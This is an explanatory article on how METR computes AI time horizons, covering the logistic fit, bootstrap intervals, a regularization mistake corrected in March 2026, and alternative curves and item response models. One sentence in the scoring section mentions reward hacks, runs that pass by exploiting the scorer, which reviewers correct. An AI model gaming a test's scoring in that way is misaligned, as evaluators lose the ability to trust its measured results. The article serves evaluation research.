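# Measurement error in AI capability evaluations: calculation mistakes, task-length limits and what lies above them

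## How an AI's time horizon is calculated

AI developers and outside evaluators measure what a language model can do by giving it tasks and counting the ones it completes. A score of 60% means little to anyone who has not seen the test, and a test that separates this year's models may be too easy for next year's. In March 2025 METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, proposed using human working time as the unit, because a layperson can picture it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours has roughly an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled software engineer two hours.

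Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) recount in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the *New York Times* compared this growth to Moore's law, the exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip, and that the now-famous chart of it helped prompt calls for a slowdown in AI development, including from Senator Bernie Sanders. They also point out that a time horizon can't be counted directly, as transistors can. It is estimated with a statistical fit that depends on a set of tasks, human times and pass marks, each with its own errors.

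METR has revised the measurement twice. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), or TH1.1, enlarged the set of tasks but kept the method of the original (TH1). TH2 followed in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed TH1.1, and METR's own review of its modelling choices also concerns that version.

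### The tasks and their human times

METR tests every model on a fixed suite of 228 tasks, called TH1.1, which come from three sources. Sixty-six are "software atomic actions" (SWAA), single steps that take a person between one and thirty seconds. Another 157 come from HCAST, which covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, with tasks that take from about a minute to many hours. The last five are machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench, which METR rates at eight hours each. One three-second task is to pick out the shell script from four file names. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies thirty times faster by writing custom code for a graphics processor. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and none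 takes more than 30 hours.

Many tasks are closely related, such as building a 3×3 crossword and building a 5×5 one. METR groups the tasks into about 80 task families of one to twenty tasks each. A model that can build one crossword can probably build the other, so the calculation accounts for families in both the weighting and the error bars.

METR sets the length of most tasks by timing paid professionals in the relevant field, who have about five years' experience on average. They work from the same instructions as the models, with their screens recorded, and earn bonuses for succeeding and for being quick. Each timed attempt is called a baseline, and a task typically has about four. METR drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people succeed, one in an hour and the other in four, the geometric mean is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours,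 while the ordinary average is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues preferred the geometric mean because a few people take far longer than the rest, and because it predicts the models' results better. In a METR note of January 2026, one of the paper's main authors estimated that using ordinary averages would make the task lengths about 25% longer.

Some SWAA tasks take less than two seconds, and the usual set-up adds several seconds of overhead. METR's own staff therefore did the SWAA tasks in a custom web application with a more accurate timer.

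If nobody completed a task, or nobody attempted it, the calculation uses an expert's estimate of how long it would take a human. Nguyen and Fithian count 29% of the suite's tasks in this group. The share is far higher among tasks of eight hours or more, where METR had measured human times for only five of 31. Both the measured and the estimated times are noisy, but the calculation treats them as exact.

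### From passes and failures to a curve

The model then attempts every task through a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands and returns the results. METR typically made eight attempts per task for TH1.1; *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's web page of current estimates, gives six. Code in the task environment scores each attempt. Many tasks are scored as right or wrong. Where the score is continuous, METR converts it to pass or fail with a threshold. On HCAST tasks, the threshold is the target that the human experts were working towards, and on RE-Bench it is the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours. Reviewers also look for reward hacks, runs that pass by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, and correct those runs' scores.

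At this point METR has, for each model, 228 human times and 228 success rates. Success generally falls as tasks get longer, and METR describes the fall with one formula:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the human time of a task and p the predicted probability that the model completes it. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and log is the natural logarithm. The two unknowns are h and β, and each model has its own pair. The formula is easier to read in terms of odds. It is equivalent to

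p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

so when a task's human time equals h, the odds are even whatever β is. That makes h the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1, halving the length of a task doubles the odds of success. With β = 0.6, halving the length multiplies the odds by only about 1.5. (Nguyen and Fithian write the same curve with logarithms to base 2, so their β is a smaller number for the same steepness.)

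A computer finds the pair of values under which the recorded passes and failures are most probable. In the notation of METR's March 2026 note on its modelling choices, it maximises the sum, over all tasks, of

w × (S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p))

where S is the share of attempts at the task that the model passed and w is a weight. The weight is one over the square root of the number of tasks in the family. A task without siblings has a weight of 1, while each task in a family of sixteen has a weight of a quarter, so that the family as a whole counts as four tasks. This is a compromise between counting every crossword in full and counting all the crosswords as one. METR repeats the fit separately for each model. Until March 2026 the sum also carried a penalty on β that flattened the curves, a mistake that METR has since corrected.

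The method adapts item response theory, a statistical approach from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together from the answers alone. METR instead fixes each task's difficulty in advance, as the logarithm of the time it takes people, and estimates only the model's ability. This allows ability to be expressed in hours and minutes instead of an abstract score, but it requires assuming that doubling the time a task takes people makes it harder for a model by the same amount, whether the task is short or long.

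Nguyen and Fithian define the time horizon separately from METR's method of estimating it. They imagine a large pool of possible tasks and consider what share of attempts a model would pass at each task length, measured by the time a human needs. If that share falls steadily as tasks get longer, the 50% time horizon is the length at which it reaches one half. METR's formula is one of several curves that could be used to estimate that point. Under this definition, the time horizon depends on the pool of tasks as well as the model, so a different pool would have a different true value, and the difference would not be measurement error.

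When a model has an even chance of success at tasks of a given length, its results fall somewhere between passing half the tasks every time and passing every task half the time. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

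### Other levels of reliability

Few people would hand over work on a coin toss, so METR also publishes an 80% time horizon. It needs no new data. Solving the formula for t gives the human time at which the predicted success rate is any chosen p:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Take a model with h = 4 hours and β = 0.6. For 80% reliability, 1/p − 1 is 0.25, and 0.25 raised to the power 1/0.6 is about 0.1. A tenth of four hours is 24 minutes. Had the slope been 1, the answer would have been a full hour. Here are the predicted success rates of two models with the same 50% time horizon of four hours:

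| Human time of task | β = 0.6 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% | 99.6% |
| 24 minutes | 80% | 91% |
| 1 hour | 70% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 30% | 20% |
| 30 hours | 23% | 12% |

These two models would sit at the same height on METR's headline chart, but they are quite different for someone who wants dependable help with half-hour jobs, so the slope matters as much as the midpoint. A slope of 0.6 is realistic. METR's March 2026 estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 were about 12 hours at 50% and about 70 minutes at 80%, which implies a slope of just under 0.6. The models in the 2025 paper had 80% time horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% ones, which implies slopes of roughly 0.8 to 1.

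Both numbers come from the same h and β, so the 80% time horizon is not an independent measurement. When a model starts to pass a few more very long tasks, its curve gets flatter, and its 80% time horizon can fall even though its results on short tasks have not changed. METR concedes this in its January note, and explains that the 80% figure began as a robustness check and that the suite had too few tasks to support a curve with many more parameters.

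A time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to the January note, the same method gave time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. The human times are also those of a newcomer, such as a freelance contractor who has never seen the project, and an experienced employee would often need less time. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a single thousand-hour task. A model with an eight-hour time horizon therefore cannot necessarily do a person's full day of work.

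### The doubling time

To measure progress, METR plots the time horizon of each leading model against its release date, with time horizons on a logarithmic scale, and fits a straight line. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. If the line climbs from one hour to eight hours in 21 months, the time horizon has doubled three times, once every seven months. Release dates enter the calculation only at this stage. Nguyen and Fithian stress that the curve for each model does not use them, so the exponential growth is a finding rather than an assumption built into the fitting procedure.

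Kwa and colleagues estimated that time horizons doubled every 207 days from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR's TH1.1 estimates were 196 days for the whole period, 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. METR did not rerun the oldest models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, on the new suite, so the whole-period estimate uses their TH1 results.

### Sampling error and systematic error

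If METR had written a different 228 tasks of the same kind, the same model would have had a different measured time horizon, because some tasks suit it and others do not. This is sampling error, and it shrinks as the number of tasks grows.

METR estimates the uncertainty in a time horizon with a bootstrap, which uses the existing task suite as a stand-in for all the suites that could have been used. The procedure draws task families at random until it has as many as the original suite, putting each one back after drawing it, so the crossword family may appear twice in one draw and not at all in the next. Within each drawn family it redraws the tasks the same way, and within each task it redraws the attempts. It then recomputes the weights, fits the curve again and records the new time horizon. METR did this 10,000 times for the 2025 paper. The 95% confidence interval is the range that holds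 the middle 95% of the results.

Redrawing in three layers keeps the interval from being too narrow, because twenty variations on one puzzle carry less information than twenty unrelated puzzles, and repeated attempts at one task carry even less. Nguyen and Fithian checked how often all of a model's attempts at a task ended the same way. If attempts were independent, given the fitted success rates, this would have happened in about 60% of the sets of attempts, but it happened in 83%. Running a model more often on the same tasks therefore does little to narrow the uncertainty in its time horizon. Adding new tasks, especially long ones, helps more. When METR increased its tasks from 170 to 228, and its long tasks from 14 to 31, the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

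The intervals are still wide. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate was about 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite, so it depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than estimates for single models, because all the models face the same tasks and a sample that happens to contain easy ones raises every time horizon at once. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the trend more than any one model's position on it. Their interval for the doubling time was 166 to 240 days, only about 19% either way.

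Systematic error pushes the estimates in one direction and does not shrink with more of the same data. Suppose METR's experts took twice as long on every task as the skilled professionals they represent. The formula depends only on the ratio h/t, so doubling every human time t would double every model's time horizon h. Having the same people time more tasks would not correct this, and the bootstrap would not detect it, because every resampled suite would contain the same doubled times.

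An error that doubled every time horizon would not affect the doubling time, because it would raise the whole line on the logarithmic chart without changing its slope. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people changed the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

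That protection depends on the error being about the same for short and long tasks. If METR's stronger experts tended to take the harder tasks, the human times for long tasks would be too short relative to the rest. The best models' time horizons would then be too low compared with those of weaker models, and the line would be too shallow. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and has asked METR for the data.

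## The calculation mistake METR corrected in March 2026

On March 3, 2026, METR lowered its estimate of the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model, from about 14.5 hours to about 12. It did so because it had found a mistake in its curve fitting, not because the model or its results on the tasks had changed. An extra term, the same for all models, had made every model's curve too flat, which raised the estimates for strong models and lowered those for weak ones.

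### A penalty on the slope

METR meant the fit to find the h and β that maximise the sum introduced earlier,

L = Σ w × (S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p))

where S is the observed success rate on a task, p the predicted one and w the task's weight. According to METR's March note, the code instead maximised

C × L − β²

with C set to 10. Subtracting β² is a form of regularization, a penalty that pulls a parameter towards zero. Statisticians often add such penalties on purpose, because a fit to a small amount of data can give extreme answers. If a model passed every task shorter than an hour and failed every longer one, for example, the most probable curve would be a vertical drop with an infinite β, and a penalty would keep β finite. C sets how heavily the data count against the penalty, so a larger C means a weaker penalty.

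This penalty flattens the curve whatever the data are. L peaks at the best-fitting slope, so making the curve slightly flatter barely lowers L but always reduces β². Some flattening therefore always raises the total. If a model's best-fitting slope is 0.70, flattening it to 0.65 cuts the penalty from 0.49 to 0.4225, a reduction of 0.0675. With C = 10, the flatter curve gets the higher total as long as L falls by less than 0.00675. Whether L falls by less than that depends on the number of tasks and the scale of the weights, so a C of 10 is neither large nor small in itself.

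METR fixed the mistake by raising C to 100,000. It left the penalty in the code because that was simpler, but the penalty no longer has any practical effect. In the same example, the flatter curve would now be chosen only if L fell by less than 0.000000675. Flattening is roughly proportional to 1/C, so a penalty that used to lower a slope by 0.05 now lowers it by about 0.000005.

METR probably could not have defended the penalty in this form as a modelling choice. It pulled the slopes towards zero for no good reason, since a slope of zero would mean that a model is as likely to complete a 30-hour task as a one-second task. METR calls this penalty "not well motivated" in its note and suggests that it could make more sense to pull each model's slope towards the average slope. Some restraint on the slopes was still a good idea. When METR tried pulling them towards the average, predictions for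 task families left out of the fit kept improving as the pull got stronger, up to the limit where all models share one slope. Nguyen and Fithian also found that a shared slope predicts better, on 11 of their 12 measures.

### Why strong and weak models moved in opposite directions

The formula for the curve can be rearranged to give the 50% time horizon from the success rate p at any one task length t:

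h = t × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a strong model completes 90% of 30-minute tasks, and its fitted curve goes through this point whatever the slope. Its odds of success are then 9 to 1. With β = 0.70, h is 30 minutes times 9^(1/0.70), or about 11.5 hours. With β = 0.65, h is about 14.7 hours, because a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

Now suppose a weak model completes only 20% of the 30-minute tasks, so that its odds are 1 to 4. Its 50% point is below 30 minutes, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a shorter task length. With β = 0.70, h is 30 minutes times (1/4)^(1/0.70), or about 4.1 minutes. With β = 0.65, it is about 3.6 minutes. The change in slope lowers this time horizon by 14%, although it raised the other one by 27%.

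If the penalty had been strong enough to overwhelm the data, β would have been zero and every curve a horizontal line. The penalty applies only to the slope, so the fit would still have set each line's height to the model's overall pass rate (with the task weights applied). A model that passed 80% of the suite would then have had an infinite time horizon, because its line would never fall to 50%. A model that passed 30% would have had a time horizon of zero. METR's penalty was far weaker, but it moved each model slightly towards one of these extremes.

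### Why the error grew as models improved

In the illustration, both curves turned about a point at 30 minutes. In a real fit, that point depends on the model and the task suite. The penalty does not restrict h, so the fitted curve must still predict the correct total number of passes, weighted by task. A flatter curve predicts fewer passes on short tasks and more on long ones, and these two changes must cancel out.

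For a small change in slope, this puts the pivot at the average task length on a logarithmic scale, with each task weighted by w × p(1 − p). The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the model has a 50% chance of passing a task, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%. Tasks that the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails therefore have little effect on the average, and the pivot sits in the middle of the tasks whose outcome is uncertain.

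For a model in the middle of the suite, those tasks extend about equally far on either side of the 50% point, so the pivot is at the 50% point and the curve can flatten without moving h. For a model near the top of the suite, many tasks are somewhat too easy but few are too hard. With a time horizon of 12 hours and a slope of about 0.6, Opus 4.6 has a predicted success rate of 37% even on a 30-hour task, and the suite contains nothing longer. Cotra reports that, of the 19 tasks rated at more than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time. For a model like this, the pivot lies among shorter tasks, where its success rate is well above 50%, so flattening the curve raises h.

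The published figures give a rough idea of how much the penalty flattened the curve. After the correction, Opus 4.6 had an 80% time horizon of about 70 minutes. METR found that the penalty had generally lowered 80% time horizons, so the old figure was presumably no higher than that. Combined with the old 50% time horizon of 14.5 hours, this implies that the old slope was at most 0.55, compared with just under 0.6 after the correction.

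The next table applies a change of about that size to four hypothetical models. The task suite is idealised, with tasks spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one second to 30 hours.

| 50% time horizon, β = 0.60 | 50% time horizon, β = 0.55 | 80% time horizon, β = 0.60 | 80% time horizon, β = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 28 seconds (−6%) | 3.0 seconds | 2.3 seconds (−23%) |
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes (no change) | 30 seconds | 24 seconds (−19%) |
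| 2 hours | 2 hours 10 minutes (+8%) | 12 minutes | 10 minutes (−12%) |
| 12 hours | 14.1 hours (+17%) | 71 minutes | 68 minutes (−5%) |

These numbers come from the formula, not METR's data, but they show the pattern METR reports. The penalty lowered the 50% time horizons of weak models, raised those of strong models and had less effect on models in between. It generally lowered 80% time horizons, with a larger effect on earlier models.

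The 80% results also follow from the position of the pivot. For the weakest model in the table, both the 50% point and the 80% point lie on the short side of the pivot. Both move down, and the 80% point moves further because it is further away. For the strongest model, the pivot is at a success rate of a little under 75%, on tasks of about two hours. That is between the two points, so the 50% time horizon goes up while the 80% time horizon goes down slightly. (With a pivot at 90%, as in the earlier illustration, both would have gone up.)

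This is why the mistake had so little visible effect for so long. GPT-4's time horizon of about four minutes is close to the middle of the idealised suite, where the penalty has almost no effect on the headline figure. As models improved, they moved towards the end of the suite, and the same line of code began to affect their results. METR notes that because Opus 4.6 is closest to the end of the suite, the data constrain its curve less, and its time horizon depends more on the assumptions of the fit.

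Because the mistake pushed the bottom of the chart down and the top up, it also made progress look somewhat faster than it was.

### The size of the correction

METR says that the correction reduced recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%. A user of LessWrong, tdko, put the fall at 10–20% for some recent models and noted that 80% time horizons had gone up a bit. For Opus 4.6 the fall was about 17%. Blockchain News recorded the original interval from METR's announcement in February, and Cotra gives the corrected one:

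| Claude Opus 4.6 | Before March 3 | After March 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | about 14.5 hours | about 12 hours |
| Bottom of the 95% interval | 6 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Top of the 95% interval | 98 hours | 66 hours |

The top of the interval fell by a third, about twice as much as the estimate itself. The old code included the penalty in every bootstrap refit. When a draw favours the model, its 50% point is further beyond the longest tasks and further from the pivot, so the penalty exaggerates it more. On the idealised suite, flattening the slope from 0.60 to 0.55 raises a time horizon of 5.3 hours by 13% and one of 66 hours by 31%. METR's old figures were too high by 13% at the bottom of the interval and by 48% at the top, so the real effect on the most favourable draws was larger than in this simple calculation.

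The mistake would have been very hard to spot by looking at Opus 4.6's curve. A curve with a time horizon of 12 hours and a slope just under 0.6 and one with a time horizon of 14.5 hours and a slope of 0.55 differ by little more than one percentage point in their predictions for tasks of up to four hours. The second, flatter curve predicts 53% success instead of 50% on 12-hour tasks, and 40% instead of 37% on 30-hour tasks. But with a slope of 0.6, a change of one percentage point in predicted success near the middle of the curve changes the time horizon by about 7%, so a difference of less than three points is enough to move it by two and a half hours.

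The corrected estimate for Opus 4.6 is well inside the old interval of 6 to 98 hours. The same is probably true of other recent models, since none of their 50% time horizons fell by more than 20%, and METR says the uncertainty from the choice of tasks is often a factor of two in both directions. This is only mildly reassuring, because the interval does not allow for calculation mistakes, which can also make the interval itself wrong. In this case, the correction lowered its upper end from 98 hours to 66.

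Still, the mistake was small compared with the other uncertainty in Opus 4.6's time horizon. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Lee (2026) quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing a single task might have changed the 14.5-hour estimate to something like eight or twenty hours. Opus 4.6 was also still the leading model after the correction, and Lee puts its time horizon at twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2.

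### How METR disclosed it

METR had added Opus 4.6 to its web page of current estimates on February 20, so the wrong figure stayed up for 11 days. The page's update log for March 3 has one line on the change: "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements." METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February also lists "a modelling error correction", with a link to a thread on X. According to tdko, METR discovered the problem itself.

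The line in the log doesn't include the direction or size of the error. METR published a technical note later in March with the penalised formula, the old and new values of C, and a comparison of the old and new estimates for every model. In the note, METR reports that the penalty tended to lower weak models' 50% time horizons and raise those of strong models. METR also makes its analysis code and raw data public, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

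Lee's article, published on April 2, after the correction, gives the corrected 12 hours in its own text but the old 14 and a half hours in the quotation from Becker. Readers comparing figures for Opus 4.6 from early 2026 need to know whether they date from before or after March 3.

METR acknowledges in its note that one clear mistake "naturally raises concerns that there might be others", and it then tests the rest of the calculation. Several of the alternatives it tries are as defensible as its own choices, and some of them change the estimate for Opus 4.6 by more than the mistake did.

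## How the choice of curve changes the estimate

METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results, but nothing known about language models requires that shape. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to online mathematics problems and treats the logistic curve as a convenient form, not as an account of how a model's reasoning degrades on harder problems. The study also tried an exponential decay, in which the chance of success falls by a constant percentage with each extra minute a human would need for the problem. Both curves gave similar rankings of the models and time horizons of the same order of magnitude. For a model whose time horizon is close to the length of METR's longest tasks, such as Claude Opus 4.6, the choice of curve can still change the estimate by several hours.

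### How failures on easy tasks raise the time horizon

In METR's formula, the logarithm of the odds of success falls linearly with the logarithm of human time, so every halving of a task's length multiplies the odds by the same factor. The formula therefore predicts near-certain success on very short tasks. For a model with a 50% time horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 1, the predicted odds of passing a three-second task are 14,400 to 1 in favor.

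Alexander Barry, the statistician who wrote METR's March note, points out that real models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy, and that these failures can distort the whole curve. If the curve gives a model a chance p of passing, the fit assigns a failure a penalty of −log(1 − p). That is 0.7 when p is 50%, but 6.9 when p is 99.9%. If a model passes only 90% of its attempts at tasks where the curve predicts 99.9%, the average penalty for those attempts is about the same as for tasks where the curve predicts 50%.

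A flatter curve fits failures on easy tasks better, because it predicts less certain success on short tasks. It also predicts more success on very long tasks, but the suite has no tasks over 30 hours to test that prediction. For a strong model, this flattening raises the 50% time horizon and lowers the 80% one, just as the penalty on the slope did. METR has corrected the penalty, but the effect of failures on easy tasks comes from the data and is still in the estimates.

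Barry measured this by marking every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed in Opus 4.6's results, then refitting the logistic curve. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% time horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. These figures imply that the slope rose from just under 0.6 to between 0.9 and 1. No other model's 50% time horizon fell substantially in this test, which Barry attributes to Opus 4.6 being closest to the end of the suite.

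So a model's measured time horizon can fall by a quarter when the model gets better at easy tasks. This is awkward for a measure of capability, although the old estimate was arguably the wrong one.

Psychophysicists, who measure how perception depends on the strength of a stimulus, have long had the same problem. They call such failures lapses. For example, someone who can see the stimulus clearly might press the wrong button because their attention wandered. As *Psychophysical measurements in children* explains, a lapse rate of 5% lowers the top of the curve from 100% to 97.5%. Researchers can estimate the lapse rate along with the rest of the curve so that lapses don't distort the threshold and slope.

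With AI models, another possible cause is a broken task or a faulty scorer, which can make a capable model fail. METR (2026) discussed this in its January note as an obstacle to measuring very high reliability. If faulty tasks capped every model's success rate at 98%, every model's estimated 99% time horizon would be zero. Measuring the 99% horizon properly would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them, whereas METR's whole suite has 228 tasks.

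### Barry's eleven alternatives

Barry fitted eleven other curves to the same data, most of them less sensitive to failures on easy tasks.

The smallest change is a reliability ceiling, which multiplies the logistic curve by 0.995, so even the easiest task has a 1 in 200 chance of failure. Barry based the figure loosely on research into how often people fail trivial tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), a study of nine existing benchmarks, had already made a similar adjustment at the bottom of the curve by including the success rate from guessing in its formula for multiple-choice tests. Barry also combined the ceiling with a "beta-binomial" version, in which all of a model's attempts at one task share a chance of success that can differ somewhat from the curve's prediction.

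The Cauchy curve replaces the logistic function with

f(x) = 1/2 + arctan(x)/π

which approaches 0 and 1 much more slowly. If a logistic curve and a Cauchy curve both pass through Opus 4.6's published time horizons, 50% at 12 hours and 80% at 70 minutes, the logistic curve predicts 99.7% success on three-second tasks and the Cauchy curve only 94%. Occasional failures on such tasks would then be no surprise.

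The Weibull curve comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long patients live or machines run. It treats failing a task as a death. The chance of surviving to length t is

p = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

where λ sets the time scale and κ sets whether the risk of failure per minute rises or falls as the task goes on. With κ = 1 the risk is constant, and the curve is the same exponential decay as in the Project Euler study.

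Two of Barry's fits, one with the logistic curve and one with the Cauchy, minimise the squared difference between predicted and observed success instead of maximising the likelihood. A failure at a predicted 99.9% chance of success then counts about four times as much as one at a predicted 50%, compared with ten times under maximum likelihood.

Four more fits assume no formula. One is a rolling average of the success rates on all tasks within a factor of two of a given length. Another, LOESS, fits a straight line around each length to the nearest half of the data, giving the closest tasks the most weight. Both curves can rise with task length, so longer tasks may come out as easier. The other two, a monotone spline and isotonic regression, cannot rise.

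In the last alternative, all the models share a single slope, and only their time horizons differ. One model's failures on easy tasks therefore can't flatten its curve without flattening the others too, although the logistic curve is no more tolerant of such failures.

Barry published estimates for some of these curves after a further correction for noise in the human times, along with the percentage by which that correction changed them. Undoing the correction gives approximate estimates for Opus 4.6 from the curves alone:

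| Curve | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slope (METR's method) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Logistic with reliability ceiling | 11.2 hours | 77 minutes |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 68 minutes |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 hours | 96 minutes |

The ceiling changes the estimate surprisingly little. One likely reason is that even when the curve allows a 1 in 200 chance of failure, each failure on an easy task still adds up to 5.3 to the log loss, compared with 0.7 when the predicted chance of failure is 50%. The shared slope has a much larger effect. The last row of the table implies a slope of about 0.84, far steeper than the slope fitted to Opus 4.6's results alone.

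The highest and lowest estimates of Opus 4.6's time horizon differ by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% and 2 at 80% across the methods Barry considered reasonable. Most of the alternatives lower the 50% time horizons of recent models, by up to 35%, and many raise the 80% time horizons, by up to 100%. For comparison, correcting the regularization mistake lowered Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon by about 17%. Estimates for other models generally depend less on the choice of curve. Even for Opus 4.6, the spread is small compared with the 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours that Cotra gives, which comes from the choice of tasks.

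### Which curve predicts best

A more flexible curve can always follow the data more closely, so Barry compared the curves on results not used to fit them. For each model and task family, he fitted each curve without that model's attempts at that family, predicted the success rates on the missing tasks, and measured the error. He left out whole families because tasks within a family are so similar.

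The shared slope did best on both of Barry's measures, squared error and likelihood. LOESS, the Weibull curve and most of the other logistic fits did less well, with scores similar to one another. Barry concludes that estimating a separate slope for each model adds noise that outweighs the benefit.

This doesn't prove that all models have the same slope, since their slopes may well differ by amounts too small to estimate from 228 tasks. Using a common slope of 0.84 also makes every model's 80% time horizon 19% of its 50% time horizon, so the 80% figures add no information. If newer models were less reliable on short tasks than their 50% time horizons suggest, the shared slope would hide it.

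### Typical tasks and average success

Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. "80% success at one hour" can therefore mean either that the model passes a one-hour task of typical difficulty 80% of the time, or that it passes 80% of attempts at randomly chosen one-hour tasks.

Suppose a model's odds of passing a one-hour task of typical difficulty are 4 to 1, or 80%. Suppose also that actual one-hour tasks vary in difficulty, so that the odds are eight times better on half of them and eight times worse on the other half. The model then passes 97% of attempts at the easier half and 33% at the harder half, for an average of 65%. The average falls below 80% because the success rate can rise by at most 20 points on the easier tasks but can fall much further on the harder ones. If the success rate on a typical task is instead 50%, the same variation gives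 odds of 8 to 1 and 1 to 8, or success rates of 89% and 11%, which still average 50%. Variation in difficulty therefore affects the 80% time horizon but not, in this symmetric case, the 50% one.

In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss (2026) estimated the gap between the time horizon for a typical task and the time horizon for average success, using an item response model that gives each task its own difficulty. At 80% success, the gap was roughly a factor of ten or more. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon was 21 minutes for a typical task and about 50 seconds for average success, while METR's published figure was 15 minutes. Moss argued that METR measured success on typical tasks and so overstated the 80% time horizons that matter in practice by about a factor of ten.

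Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's 2025 paper, replied that METR's method is closer to measuring average success. The data METR fits near one hour include every attempt at every task of about that length, whether hard or easy, and METR never estimates which of those tasks is typical. Barry agreed, explaining that when a fit has no separate difficulty for each task, differences in difficulty between tasks of similar length make the curve flatter. Moss accepted that the claim about typical tasks was wrong.

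The estimates still differed. For what Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% time horizon was 42 minutes, while Moss's figure for 80% average success was about 5 minutes. Barry suspected that Moss's model had counted errors in experts' estimates of human times as real differences in difficulty, which would make the scatter too large. Barry's own Bayesian model, which calculated time horizons using only tasks with baselines, gave 80% figures about twice as high as METR's for recent AI models. Estimates of the task length at which average success is 80% therefore depend heavily on how much of the scatter is real, and they varied more between these analyses than between Barry's eleven curves.

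### Letting the data set the relation between time and difficulty

Barry's parametric curves all assume some fixed relation between human time and difficulty. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian estimated this relation from METR's results for 26 models on the 228 tasks. They write the log odds that model j passes a task of human time t as

α_j − β f(log₂ t)

Here α_j is model j's ability, β is one slope for all models, and f converts human time into difficulty. If f is a straight line, this is the logistic curve with a shared slope. Nguyen and Fithian instead use a monotone spline, a smooth curve that never falls and is made of several joined pieces. They fix its two ends because otherwise f could stretch or shift without changing any prediction.

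METR had considered splines before. The January note says a monotone spline would be better than the two-parameter curve, but that METR wanted a method people could easily understand and had to repeat the fit about 300,000 times, mostly for the confidence intervals. When Barry tried splines in March, they did no better than the shared slope. Nguyen and Fithian think this is because he fitted a separate spline for each model. They fitted a single f to all 26 models, so every model's results help determine its shape.

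They also built a fuller item response model, in which a task's difficulty is the sum of the value f gives for its human time, an effect for its family and an effect for the task itself. If one crossword is harder for models than its human time suggests, the others probably are too. The family effect captures this and replaces METR's weighting by family size. The sizes of both effects can vary with task length. To get a success curve, Nguyen and Fithian average over these effects for a new task from a new family, so their time horizons refer to average success across tasks rather than success on a typical task.

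The item response model also includes a correlation parameter, because repeated attempts at a task tend to end the same way. An AI model that fails a task once will probably fail it again, for reasons beyond its general ability and the task's difficulty. The parameter reduces the influence of repeated attempts.

Nguyen and Fithian compared both of their fits with the shared-slope logistic curve, which had already beaten METR's method on most measures. They split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group from a fit to the other four. This is a stricter test than Barry's because they held out a family's results for all models at once. Barry held out a family for one model at a time, so the other models' results on it could still influence the shared slope.

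The comparison used four scores. Two of them, the log score and the Brier score (a squared error), measure the accuracy of the predicted probabilities. The other two measure the accuracy of the 50% and 80% time horizons directly. For an 80% time horizon, the penalty is 0.8 for each failure on a task shorter than the estimate and 0.2 for each success on a longer task. These penalties balance at the length where the true success rate is 80%, so an estimate there gets the best score on average. Using each score with three ways of weighting the tasks (every task equally, every family equally, and METR's square-root compromise) gives 12 scores. Both new fits did better than the baseline on all 12.

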